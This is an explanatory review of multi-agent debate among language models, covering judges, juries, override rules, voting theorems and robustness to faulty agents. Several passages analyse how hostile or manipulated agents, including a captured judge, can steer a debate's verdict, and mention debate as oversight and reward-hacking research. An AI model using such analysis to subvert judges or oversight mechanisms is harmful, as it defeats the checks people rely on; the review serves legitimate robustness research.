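# Mediators, judges and override rules in debates among language models, and how they withstand faulty agents

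## What a debate among language models is, and who decides its outcome

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A rule or a further model then combines the results into one output. Researchers use debate mostly to improve accuracy on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and in fields such as medicine and software security to catch mistakes a single model would miss. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, the earliest from 2023, and found no widely accepted definition of the method. In some studies the models must end on a common answer, in others they may finish in disagreement, and in others a judge is in charge.

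### Propose, debate, decide

Papers usually call the participating models agents. A debater is any agent that proposes and revises an answer. Suppose we ask five debaters, "Which planet has the most known moons?" The right answer is Saturn, but Jupiter led for a few months in early 2023, and plenty of text from that time still names Jupiter.

In the proposing stage, each debater answers alone. Three write Saturn and two write Jupiter. In the debating stage, each one reads the other four answers and writes a new one. The two Jupiter debaters quote a news report from February 2023 with an exact count, and one of the Saturn debaters, which had offered no source, switches. The tally is now three to two for Jupiter. The group could continue for more rounds, but eventually the deciding stage has to turn the five responses into one output, using a procedure called the decision rule. Different rules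 can give different results from the same five responses. A majority vote outputs Jupiter. A unanimity rule sends the debaters back for another round. A judge that reads the exchange and notices the date of the news report outputs Saturn.

The debater's switch from Saturn to Jupiter is called corruption, because a right answer became wrong. A change from wrong to right is called correction. If the last two Saturn debaters had also switched, the group would have reached full convergence, meaning that all the agents had moved to the same answer, right or wrong.

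*Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a real case of this sort. Two debaters both chose the correct option on a multiple-choice question in the early rounds. One of them then argued that no option fitted perfectly and switched to a different one, and the untrained model in charge of the debate did not recover the correct answer.

### Two origins

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In this zero-sum game, two agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey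 every destination, because each debater wins by producing the one fact that defeats the other's case. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. In their small test, agents competed by revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Five years later Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, also used the word "debate", but for a procedure with no judge and no contest. Copies of one model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems was 81.8%, against 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without exchange. These figures are for an early ChatGPT model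 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper's observations about agreement have aged better. Although nothing in theory guarantees that such a group converges, theirs almost always did, and Du and colleagues called the models "agreeable". This readiness to agree helps a group converge, but it also gives influence to an agent that is confident and wrong. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

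Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separate the two traditions because they have different aims. Debate before a judge is meant to help someone weaker than the debaters tell a right answer from a wrong one, while debate among equals is meant to help the group answer better than its members would alone. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other. Debate before a judge is now also used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the debating model learns from a reward set by a judge's verdicts, and an extra turn of rebuttal helped more when the judge was weak.

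### Debaters, advocates and coordinators

Debaters differ in whether they may change their answer. An advocate is a debater with an assigned answer or party to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a strict version of this role, in which the debater must argue for its statement until the end and may not concede. Elasky and colleagues use a looser arrangement, in which a proposer writes its own solution and a critic can agree with it or not. A judge learns nothing from an advocate's persistence, because the model would have persisted whatever the truth, but an objection from a critic that was free to agree is at least some evidence against the solution.

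A debate also needs a coordinator, a general term for whatever routes messages, ends the debate or forms the output. A mediator is a coordinator that steers the exchange or drafts a synthesis for the debaters to accept or reject, while a judge reads the arguments and picks the answer. A jury is a group of models that vote on a finished debate in which they did not argue. "Orchestrator", a term from software engineering, usually means a coordinator that hands out tasks and messages. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38.4% of the 151 designs they counted and a moderator or leader in 17.2%. Some designs give one model several of these roles.

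In published systems, an agent's title is a poor guide to how much influence it has on the outcome. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), advocates argue over which of two texts is better, and a "judge" scores their arguments and gives feedback. A jury of models with personas, such as a retired professor of ethics, then reads the transcript and decides the verdict by majority vote. The judge's score counts only if the jury ties.

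### Who speaks, who forms the output, and whether it binds

Descriptions of debate systems often run three matters together: who may speak to whom, who forms the output, and whether that output binds anyone.

Researchers represent the communication channels as a graph. In *Topology Matters* (2025), for instance, a link from one agent to another means that the second sees the first's output. If every agent speaks to every other, *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way links, so five debaters need twenty. A chain of five has four links, and each agent reads only its predecessor's output. In a star, all messages pass through a centre, and in a tree, they travel along branches. Each link adds text that the receiving model must process. A chain requires little processing but passes an early error to every later agent, and a star depends entirely on its centre. According to Motger and colleagues,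 72.2% of designs connect every agent to every other, more by convention than because anyone had compared the alternatives.

The shape of a debate does not determine who forms its output. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats the two as separate design choices, although a hierarchy hints at who will decide. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, agents stand in for lawmakers. A mediator drafts several candidate statements, the agents rate how well each draft represents them, and the draft with the highest mean rating becomes the group's statement for that round. The agents never see one another's messages, so the debate has a star shape with the mediator at the center, but the agents choose the statement through their ratings. The mediator still influences the outcome because the agents can choose only from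 its drafts.

In the review by Motger and colleagues, the debaters decide collectively in 52.3% of designs and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% are hybrids, in which the debaters usually try to agree first. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses a hybrid for logic puzzles, in which a supervisor decides only when the debaters fail to reach a majority.

Tillmann warns that papers do not always use "consensus" and "majority vote" in the same sense. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, distinguish consensus rules from voting rules. Under their consensus rules, the agents work on one shared solution until enough of them endorse it: more than half for a majority, more than 66% for a supermajority, and all of them for unanimity. Under their voting rules, the agents keep rival solutions until the end and then choose among them.

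A ruling can also be binding, in which case it becomes the output, or advisory, in which case its recipients can ignore it. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, isolates this difference with a small institution of two agents, where one proposes an action and the other reviews it. The reviewer might be allowed to advise only, to reject the proposal on set grounds, or to replace any decision it likes. The same review, word for word, can therefore leave the proposal in place or overturn it, depending on the reviewer's authority.

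### Directions of override

An override occurs when one party replaces a decision that would otherwise have stood. In the most familiar case, a judge overrides the debaters, as when the judge in the moon example answers Saturn even though most of the debaters chose Jupiter. A worse judge can use the same power to reject a correct majority answer.

Debaters can also hold power over a coordinator. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), a mediator proposes a settlement, and the parties may agree, disagree or suggest alternatives. A right of refusal limits the damage a bad mediator can do, but if acceptance must be unanimous, any debater can block a settlement, including one that is faulty or hostile.

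A third possibility is a rule that favours a minority over the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different vendors debate 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%). That is often enough to make overturning some votes worthwhile, but a rule that always backed the dissenter would pick a wrong answer on the other three quarters. He, Qiao and colleagues therefore train a small statistical classifier on features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position and whether it brought new arguments. They overturn the vote only when the classifier's score is high enough.

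The last check, an evidence gate, comes from outside the conversation. It lets an override take effect only if the override comes with a record that a program can check. In the version that Ali tests, the reviewer must show from the task data that the proposal breaks a binding constraint and that its replacement does not. For the moon question, a gate might require a catalogue listing for each planet and count the entries. Persuasive wording does not help an override pass such a gate, but the gate also blocks improvements that its rules don't cover. In Ali's design, a reviewer cannot replace a proposal that breaks no constraint, even with a better one.

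### Faulty, manipulated and Byzantine agents

The harm an override can do depends on what is wrong with the agent that holds it. A faulty agent often errs unintentionally, like a debater whose only source on moons dates from February 2023. A manipulated agent pushes a wrong answer or a forbidden action because someone has altered its instructions or sources, for example by planting that old report in the database it searches. A Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing, may behave in any way, such as telling one peer Saturn and another Jupiter. This is the most pessimistic assumption, so a guarantee that holds against Byzantine agents also covers the milder cases. Few designers start from it; *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) observes that most existing frameworks treat errors as unintentional hallucinations.

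Usage varies here too. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count honest error and deliberate deviation as the two forms of Byzantine behaviour, because the remaining agents cannot tell them apart. A debater receives only text from its peers. The debater with the stale source and the debater ordered to argue for Jupiter will both quote the same report, give the same count and hold their ground when challenged. Stated confidence does not distinguish them, because a hostile agent can claim any level of confidence; in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, it reports the maximum. Inconsistent messages expose an agent only if somebody compares them, which may not happen in a network without a centre.

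An agent instructed to make errors can also come to behave like an honest one. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), researchers rewrote agents' profiles so that they would produce errors, but some of these agents gradually lost track of that assignment and followed other agents' requests to fix the mistakes. Telling a sabotaging agent from an honest but mistaken one requires information that the transcript usually lacks, such as the agent's instructions, the origin of its sources or its record over many questions. The distinction matters because an honest agent that was wrong in one round may be right in the next, and a system that expels it loses that answer.

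### What each kind of evidence can show

A paper that presents a new debate system shows that the system can be built and how it scored with particular models, but seldom shows which part of the design produced the score. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate. They consider comparisons across studies unreliable because papers leave many of these decisions unstated. A mathematical proof shows what must follow from its assumptions, such as voters making errors independently, but it can't show that language models meet those assumptions.

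Controlled comparisons among honest agents close part of the gap. Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules and changed nothing else, so they can attribute differences in accuracy to the rule. Because such experiments include no attacker, they don't show how the winning rule behaves under attack. Tests of judges have debaters argue before a judge that knows less or reasons less well than they do. The baseline is often consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge unopposed. These tests measure whether the judge should be trusted to decide the outcome. Experiments on override rules, like Ali's, keep the messages the same and vary only how much authority they carry, which separates the effect of the override power from the skill of the agent using it.

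In other experiments, researchers plant a fault and measure the damage, and the result depends heavily on the fault they plant. *On the Resilience* used faulty agents and found that accuracy dropped least in a hierarchy, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in a flat group and 23.7% in a chain. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) damaged messages instead, and the flat structure kept 53.0% of its task success while the hierarchy and the chain kept about 3%. The hierarchy in the older study had a superior that compared several versions of the same work, and the flat structure in the newer one had a second, direct route for the needed information. This redundancy protected them more than their shape did.

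Trials of defences usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of wrong answers under attack among the questions that a group answers correctly without one. A low rate is good evidence that a defence works against the attacks in the trial, but much weaker evidence that it works against an attacker who has studied it.

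## How mediators and judges are built in published systems

In most published systems, the mediator or judge is the same kind of model as the debaters, with a different prompt. Ordinary code passes it the messages, counts the rounds and acts on its reply. The prompt and code determine its power by setting which text it receives, which replies it may give, and what happens after each reply.

### A judge that can end the debate

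A model that rechecks its own work tends to repeat its first answer. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to prevent this with two debaters and a judge. The affirmative debater answers first. The negative debater's prompt states that it disagrees, so it has to find objections and an answer of its own. After each round, the judge reads the full transcript and decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate ends with the answer the judge favours. Otherwise, another round follows. After three rounds, the judge must extract an answer from the transcript even if it has not judged any solution correct.

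One worked example is a Chinese phrase that reads word for word as "eat up an enemy division" and means to destroy one. The affirmative debater defended the literal translation, and the negative debater proposed "eliminate". After the first round, the judge declared no preference, so the debate continued. After the second, the judge ruled for "eliminate", which suited the military context better, and the affirmative debater could not contest the ruling.

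GPT-3.5-Turbo alone scored 26.0% on 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, a majority vote over several of its answers scored 29.5%, and the debate scored 37.0%. The debate generated about two and a half times as much text as a single step-by-step answer. The models are long out of date, but two of the paper's side experiments still provide evidence about the design.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues made the judge extract an answer at a fixed round instead of letting it choose when to stop. Translation quality was highest when they stopped after the first round, but it was still lower than when the judge chose. Most debates needed only one round, and further argument did harm once the debate had produced a good answer. In the other experiment, they added debaters, and human ratings of the translations fell from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and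 3.49 with four. They read a sample of these debates and found that the debaters lost track of one another's views and that the judge had more trouble extracting an answer. A judge that reads the full history can lose track of a long debate, although the history keeps it well informed in a short one.

### A judge that coaches while a jury decides

D3, the system in which Harrasse and colleagues have advocates argue over which of two texts is better, gives its judge a smaller share of the decision. The multi-round version works like this:

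1. Each advocate reads the transcript so far and writes an argument for its text.
2. The judge scores both sides from 1 to 20 on each of six criteria, such as accuracy and how well an advocate answers its opponent. It also writes feedback for each advocate.
3. The code adds the arguments, scores and feedback to the transcript.
4. The code ends the debate if the scores have settled, if the debate has used up its budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or if it has reached the maximum number of rounds. Otherwise it returns to step 1.
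5. Each juror reads the whole transcript and votes. The majority wins, and the judge's score breaks a tie.

The jury can reject the judge's view, and its verdict is final. But the jurors read the judge's scores before they vote, so the judge has more influence than its formal role suggests. None of the reported comparisons includes a jury that votes without seeing the scores. One of the judge's prompts also asks for feedback that will lead to "more divergent scores in future rounds". The judge is therefore trying to widen the same score gap that it measures and that the code uses to decide when to stop.

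The paper also gives two versions of the tie-break. Its main text awards the tie to the side with the higher cumulative score, while its algorithm listing uses the final score. Suppose the judge scores the first round 90 to 80 and the second 84 to 86. The first text wins on the cumulative score, 174 to 166, but the second wins on the final score. The tie-break is the judge's only binding power over the verdict, but the discrepancy will seldom matter, because with five jurors and two texts a tie can arise only if a juror rates the texts equally.

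Harrasse and colleagues measured how often each method agreed with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. A single GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed 72.5% of the time and used about 850 tokens per comparison. Multi-round D3 reached 86.3% with 4,650 tokens. In another version, three advocates for each text write in parallel, a model merges their arguments into one defence, and the judge scores once. This version reached 85.1% with 3,050 tokens. The stopping rule ended 58% of the multi-round debates by the second round. When the researchers forced debates to continue after the scores had settled, only 6% of the verdicts changed.

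### An adjudicator that rules on single exchanges

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system for debating questions that have no answer key. The positions are defeasible, meaning that a better argument could in principle defeat them. The main example is free will. Each debater argues from a philosophical outlook, such as empiricism, and keeps a record of its position, with a thesis at the top, claims below it, and evidence, assumptions and definitions at the bottom. Every item has a strength between 0 and 1.

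In each round, every debater challenges items in every other debater's record, and the challenged debater refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers. A separate model, the adjudicator, rules on each challenge and its reply. It makes no arguments, holds no position and isn't told which debater has which outlook. The debaters' wording may still reveal their outlooks, since an empiricist and a believer in revelation justify their claims differently.

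The adjudicator gives each side a logic score and an ethics score between 0 and 1, using a system of logic and a system of ethics that the user has chosen. The user also sets a weight *w* for logic, and ethics gets the rest:

total = *w* × logic score + (1 − *w*) × ethics score

A threshold, τ, then settles the verdict:

- If the challenger's total is higher by at least τ, the critique is valid.
- If the defender's total is higher by at least τ, the rebuttal is valid.
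- Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

The weights can change the outcome even when the arguments stay the same. Suppose the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.8, and τ is 0.1. The challenger wins by 0.3 if only logic counts, and the defender wins by 0.3 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, both total 0.65, so the exchange is unresolved.

These verdicts bind the debaters' records. A defender that loses can't appeal. It must weaken at least one item, by an amount it chooses, and list the objection as one it hasn't fully answered. A defender that wins gains 0.02 on the item it defended, up to a limit of 0.15 over the debate. An unresolved exchange adds an open question to the record. Since no item may be stronger than the weakest item it rests on, losing a dispute over one definition can weaken everything that depends on it. The code then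 recomputes the strength of the thesis as the average strength of its *n* claims times *n*/(*n* + 1), so four claims averaging 0.6 give 0.48. The debate runs for a fixed number of rounds and outputs all the final records rather than a single answer.

Giovannelli and Kent tested the adjudicator by changing only its standard. An empiricist and a supernaturalist, who accepts faith as a source of knowledge, debated free will ten times under each setting, from the same starting records. The empiricist did better in eight of the ten debates when only logic counted, and in all ten with equal weights. The supernaturalist did better in nine when only a duty-based ethics counted.

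Other figures suggest that the reversal is less complete than it looks. Under the ethics-only standard, 73.2% of exchanges ended unresolved, against 7.8% under logic alone, because the debaters had mostly argued about logic and evidence. The two theses also finished equally strong, at 0.52, and the tally of who "did better" is a count of the adjudicator's verdicts. Still, the experiment isolates the coordinator better than most, and it shows that the coordinator's standard can change which side a debate favours, though it can't settle which standard is right.

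The adjudicator also has no means of checking facts. The published example of a final record cites "Smith et al. (2024)" for a study of brain recordings. An opponent may dispute such a source, but the process has no step for looking it up. One response is to restrict what evidence advocates may cite.

The cost rises steeply with the number of debaters, *n*. If each debater may issue *S* challenges to each of the others, the adjudicator rules on up to *S* × *n*(*n* − 1) exchanges per round, ten times as many for five debaters as for two. A five-round debate between two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini cost about $2 and took between 17 and 20 minutes.

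### Judges on call, and sessions in parallel

In MADISSE, the judges step in only when the debaters fail to agree. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, designed the system to check whether a summary is faithful, that is, supported by its source document. Two of the four debaters are assigned the initial belief that the summary is faithful, and the other two that it isn't. Unlike strict advocates, they may change sides later.

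In each round the debaters read one another's arguments in shuffled order, then write a new argument and a label. If all four give the same label, the debate ends with that label and no judge is used. If they still disagree after three rounds, several adjudicators each read the final arguments in a different random order and give a label, and the majority decides. The shuffling protects against models that favour whatever they read first or last. When a disagreement persists, the code can also change the debaters' instructions to make them more open to one another's views. This speeds up convergence, but it puts as much pressure on debaters who are right as on those who are wrong.

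Koupaee and colleagues added parallel sessions because an adjudicator may pick the wrong side, or a debater may talk the others out of a right answer. Either error stays inside the session where it happens. The system can therefore run three separate sessions on the same summary and take a majority vote over their labels, so that two correct sessions outvote a wrong one. The safeguard fails if two sessions make the same mistake, which is a real possibility because every session uses the same model and reads the same document.

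The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones. On summaries of meetings, Llama 3 70B scored 68.2% alone, 75.1% with one debate session and 77.4% with three. Three sessions also beat one on two other collections, but on XSum, a collection of news summaries, three sessions scored 74.7% and one scored 75.1%. The assigned beliefs mattered more than the extra sessions. Without assigned beliefs, a single session on the meeting summaries scored 69.1%, the same as a majority vote over repeated answers from one model. Three sessions of four debaters can take up to 36 debating turns before adjudication begins.

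### Where the designs differ

Giovannelli and Kent keep judging and arguing strictly separate, but other designs mix them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one of the four debaters also combines the debate into a single answer. Like the others, it compares its previous answer with its peers' and says whether it will keep it, so it has its own position to defend when it writes the combined answer. *The Confident Liar* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its synthesizer may not add arguments or evidence, and on factual questions it must choose among the candidates the debaters discussed. This keeps the synthesizer's own opinion out of the result, but if both debaters wrongly say that Jupiter has the most known moons, the synthesizer must answer Jupiter even if it would have correctly answered Saturn on its own.

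*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews several evaluation systems, including CourtEval, which reverses the usual order of debate and ruling. A grader first scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender argues for the text, and the grader then revises its score. The other agents can therefore contest a ruling, although the grader that made it also decides whether to change it. None of the four systems above lets a debater appeal a ruling. Designs with vetoes and appeals form a separate family.

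Systems differ in whether the judge is told who made each argument. D3 removes the source of each argument before the judge and jurors read it. Liang and colleagues tell their judge which side is which. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the judge ruled for the negative side in 124 of 200 debates and for the affirmative in 67. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. On hard tasks, they say, the side that answers first tends to make a mistake that the other side corrects. But the negative side also spoke last in each round, and a judge that favoured the latest argument would have produced the same pattern.

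Liang and colleagues then replaced one of the GPT-4 debaters with GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the weaker model on the negative side, GPT-4's affirmative side won 120 to 77. With the weaker model on the affirmative side, GPT-4's negative side won 136 to 52. They concluded that a judge prefers debaters built on its own model. But GPT-4 was also the better model on both of their tasks, so it may have won many of those debates on merit. Separating the two explanations would require testing a GPT-3.5 judge on the same pairings, which they didn't do. They advise using one model for every role or giving the judge a model that neither debater uses, which is a reasonable precaution under either explanation.

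Even when names are hidden, the order of the texts can influence a judge. Harrasse and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the two texts in opposite orders. A single juror without a persona reached the same verdict both times in 81.7% of cases, and a jury of five with personas did so in 94.8%.

Judges differ in whether they score arguments or answers. Liang and colleagues ask their judge which answer is correct. The D3 judge scores the advocates' arguments, and only the jurors rate the texts. A good text with a clumsy advocate can therefore lose with the judge but win with the jury. The adjudicator for defeasible questions judges smaller units and never considers a whole position at once. Scoring arguments makes a ruling easier to inspect, since a reader can see which exchange decided it. But it is a good guide to the truth only where the better answer tends to have the better argument,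 and a fluent debater can argue well for a false claim.

**Either a program or a model can make the final decision.** D3 and MADISSE use several judges or jurors, and a program does the counting. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) gives the program more control. Its model coordinator only picks the next speaker, under rules that guarantee turns to one juror even when that juror is in the minority. The program polls all twelve jurors every twelve turns. It announces a verdict only if they are unanimous, and declares a hung jury after three consecutive votes in which nobody changes sides. MAJ-EVAL, another system in Yu's review, has groups of agents debate separately, then gives their feedback to another model, which writes the final scores.

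Nobody can flatter or mislead a program that counts votes, and its errors are easy to trace. But unlike the judge in the moon example, it can't detect an outdated source.

### Whether the judge caused the gain

Getting a debate system to run takes work. Giovannelli and Kent have to validate every record and request a new one when the format is wrong, and they expect smaller models to struggle with it. Even when a system runs and scores well, the score doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because a debate also generates more text than a single model, often forces disagreement and may add a vote at the end.

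When researchers have tested the parts of their systems separately, the judge's contribution has seemed modest. Liang and colleagues varied the models used as debaters and judge in a translation task. With GPT-3.5-Turbo in both roles, human raters gave the translations 3.69 out of 5. Replacing the judge with the weaker Vicuna-13b lowered the score to 3.47, while replacing the debaters instead lowered it to 3.25, so the debaters' ability mattered about twice as much as the judge's.

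Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury and found that one juror without a persona agreed with human verdicts 72.5% of the time, five such jurors 81.3%, and five with personas 85.1%. They tested no version without the judge, so its contribution is unknown. The lone juror's score is identical to that of a single judge without a debate, so either debate did not help a lone juror or that version had no debate. The size of the gain also depends on the underlying model. With Llama 3 70B in every role, D3 scored 73.9% on 100 questions, against 68.3% for a single judge. ChatEval, an older system in which models with different personas discuss the texts, scored 73.1%, about one question fewer than D3.

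MADISSE comes closest to a test without a judge. Besides the vote over session labels, Koupaee and colleagues tried a majority vote over the final labels of all twelve debaters, which leaves out the adjudicators. On the four collections of summaries, this scored 78.1%, 69.3%, 69.1% and 73.6%, compared with 77.4%, 70.6%, 69.0% and 74.7% when the adjudicators' rulings were included. Each method did better on two collections, and the largest difference was 1.3 points. The adjudicators rule only in sessions that end in disagreement, so they could have only a limited effect on the scores. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing a judge with majority and unanimous votes.

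## What theory says about voting, convergence and hostile participants

In MADISSE, a majority vote came close to matching the adjudicators, although the program that counts votes understands none of the arguments. The usual explanation is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and it makes two assumptions about the voters:

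- Every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
- The voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.

Under Condorcet's theorem, if voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A single toss often comes up wrong, but a long run seldom contains more wrong results than right ones.

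### Five voters, some of them hostile

Suppose that Saturn and Jupiter are the only possible answers to the moon question, and that each of five debaters independently picks Saturn with probability *p* = 0.7. The majority is right if three, four or five of them do so:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The group is therefore right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for one debater. Eleven debaters would reach 92.2% and twenty-one would reach 97.4%. If each debater were right only 40% of the time, a group of five would be right 31.7% of the time, and adding more debaters would lower that figure further.

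An attacker could take over some of the five voters and make them always vote for the wrong answer. This is the worst case because it assumes the attacker knows which answer is right.

| Hostile debaters | Honest votes needed | Majority is right | One debater picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 70% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 65.2% | 56% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 34.3% | 42% |
| 3 | impossible | 0% | 28% |

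One hostile debater is enough to make the group less reliable than a single honest debater. With two hostile debaters, the three honest ones still hold a majority, but the vote is correct only if all three are right. Picking one debater at random would then be more reliable than counting the votes.

When a judge decides the debate, an attacker who controls even several debaters may not change the ruling, because a good judge can still prefer the better-supported answer. But if the attacker controls the judge, they can determine the ruling regardless of what the debaters write.

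Whether a judge or a vote is safer depends on whether the attacker can choose which model to capture. Suppose an honest judge is right 83.7% of the time, and assume, generously, that a captured debater never sways it. If the attacker captures one of the six models at random, the judge stays honest five times in six and the ruling is right 69.7% of the time, slightly better than the vote's 65.2%. If the attacker can choose, it captures the judge, and the ruling is never right.

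Real questions often have more than two answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of the theorem for *K* possible answers, in which the right answer needs only to be the most probable one. It can win even if each agent gives it much less than half the time, because the wrong votes are split. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If the number of agents *N* is larger than *K*/Δ², the probability of a correct vote is at least

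1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

This guarantee is for large groups. When each agent chooses between two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, it requires at least 13 agents. Choi and colleagues give another bound for small groups whose members are right more than half the time. For five agents who are each right 70% of the time, that bound guarantees only a 33% chance that the majority is right, while the exact chance is 83.7%.

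### When agents err together

Independence is the harder of Condorcet's two assumptions for language models to meet. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat as examples of these influences. Copies of one model also share training data and a prompt, and they often search the same documents.

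Suppose we change the example so that the available evidence is sound on nine questions in ten, and each debater is right 75% of the time on those. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading, like the news report from February 2023, and each debater is right only 25% of the time. Each debater is still right 70% of the time on average, but a majority vote of five is now right 81.7% of the time instead of 83.7%. The gap widens as the group grows. With independent errors, the group's accuracy would approach 100%, but here it approaches 90%, because a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

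Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general theorem of this kind. They assume that voters are independent once the circumstances are fixed, and that circumstances that help voters are at least as common as those that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are then more reliable, but as the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. More voters cannot make up for bad evidence. If all five debaters have read only the old news report, a sixth copy of the model that has read the same report adds no information.

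Voters can also influence one another directly. In one classical model, every voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability *c* and otherwise decides alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time when deciding alone. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.7(1 − *c*), which falls below one half once *c* exceeds about 0.29. Above that level, a very large group does no better than its leader. If the leader is hostile and the others copy it 30% of the time, each of them is right 49% of the time, and a group of many thousands almost always gets the answer wrong even though the attacker controls only one voter.

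Debate creates this kind of dependence by design, since debaters read one another's answers before the vote. But it can also give all of them evidence that only one had at first. Debate therefore helps a vote only if each debater's accuracy rises enough to make up for the loss of independence.

### Debate as a fair game

Choi and colleagues modeled this trade mathematically. They represent an agent's belief as a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's number divided by the total. It then reads the others' answers and its own previous one, and adds 1 to an answer's number each time that answer appears.

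Suppose five identical debaters start with weights of 7 for Saturn and 3 for Jupiter, so each picks Saturn with probability 70%, and each reads all the answers. If the first round produces three votes for Saturn and two for Jupiter, the weights become 10 and 5, and belief in Saturn falls to 66.7%. If it produces four and one, they become 11 and 4, and belief rises to 73.3%. The average belief over all possible results, weighted by their probability, is exactly 70%.

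This holds in general. Let *p* be the belief in the right answer, *S* the total of the numbers and *n* the number of answers read. On average *np* of those answers are right, so the expected belief after the round is

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. An individual debate can move strongly towards the truth or away from it, but these shifts average out to zero. Since the debaters' expected accuracy doesn't rise, any advantage over a single agent has to come from the vote.

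In this example, debate makes the vote slightly worse because the debaters become more likely to be wrong together, although their average accuracy doesn't change. A vote on their first answers is right 83.7% of the time. After one round of exchange, all five hold the same new belief, shifted up or down by chance in the first round, and a vote on their second answers is right 82.6% of the time. If they start with the same 70% belief but hold it more weakly, at 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 7 and 3, the second vote is right only 78.0% of the time.

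The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, and so do agents that read nobody else. The condition can fail in a chain or a ring, where neighbours see different answers and their beliefs diverge. It can also fail for fully connected agents that start with different beliefs, although their pooled belief is still a martingale if they all hold their beliefs equally firmly.

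### How well the model fits

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. A centralised arrangement, in which one agent combined the others' responses in each round, did worst on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 43.0% on arithmetic after two rounds, while the vote scored 99.0%.

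Debate beat voting in some cases. When the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. Different personas may give the agents different things to tell one another, though the lead is only about five questions out of 272.

These results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat a vote. Part of the disagreement may come from how a program extracts the final answer from each response. Choi and colleagues compared two approaches on a set of school mathematics problems. With the older extraction method, which marked some right answers as wrong, debate beat the vote 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every agent to finish with its answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate 94.0% to 88.7%.

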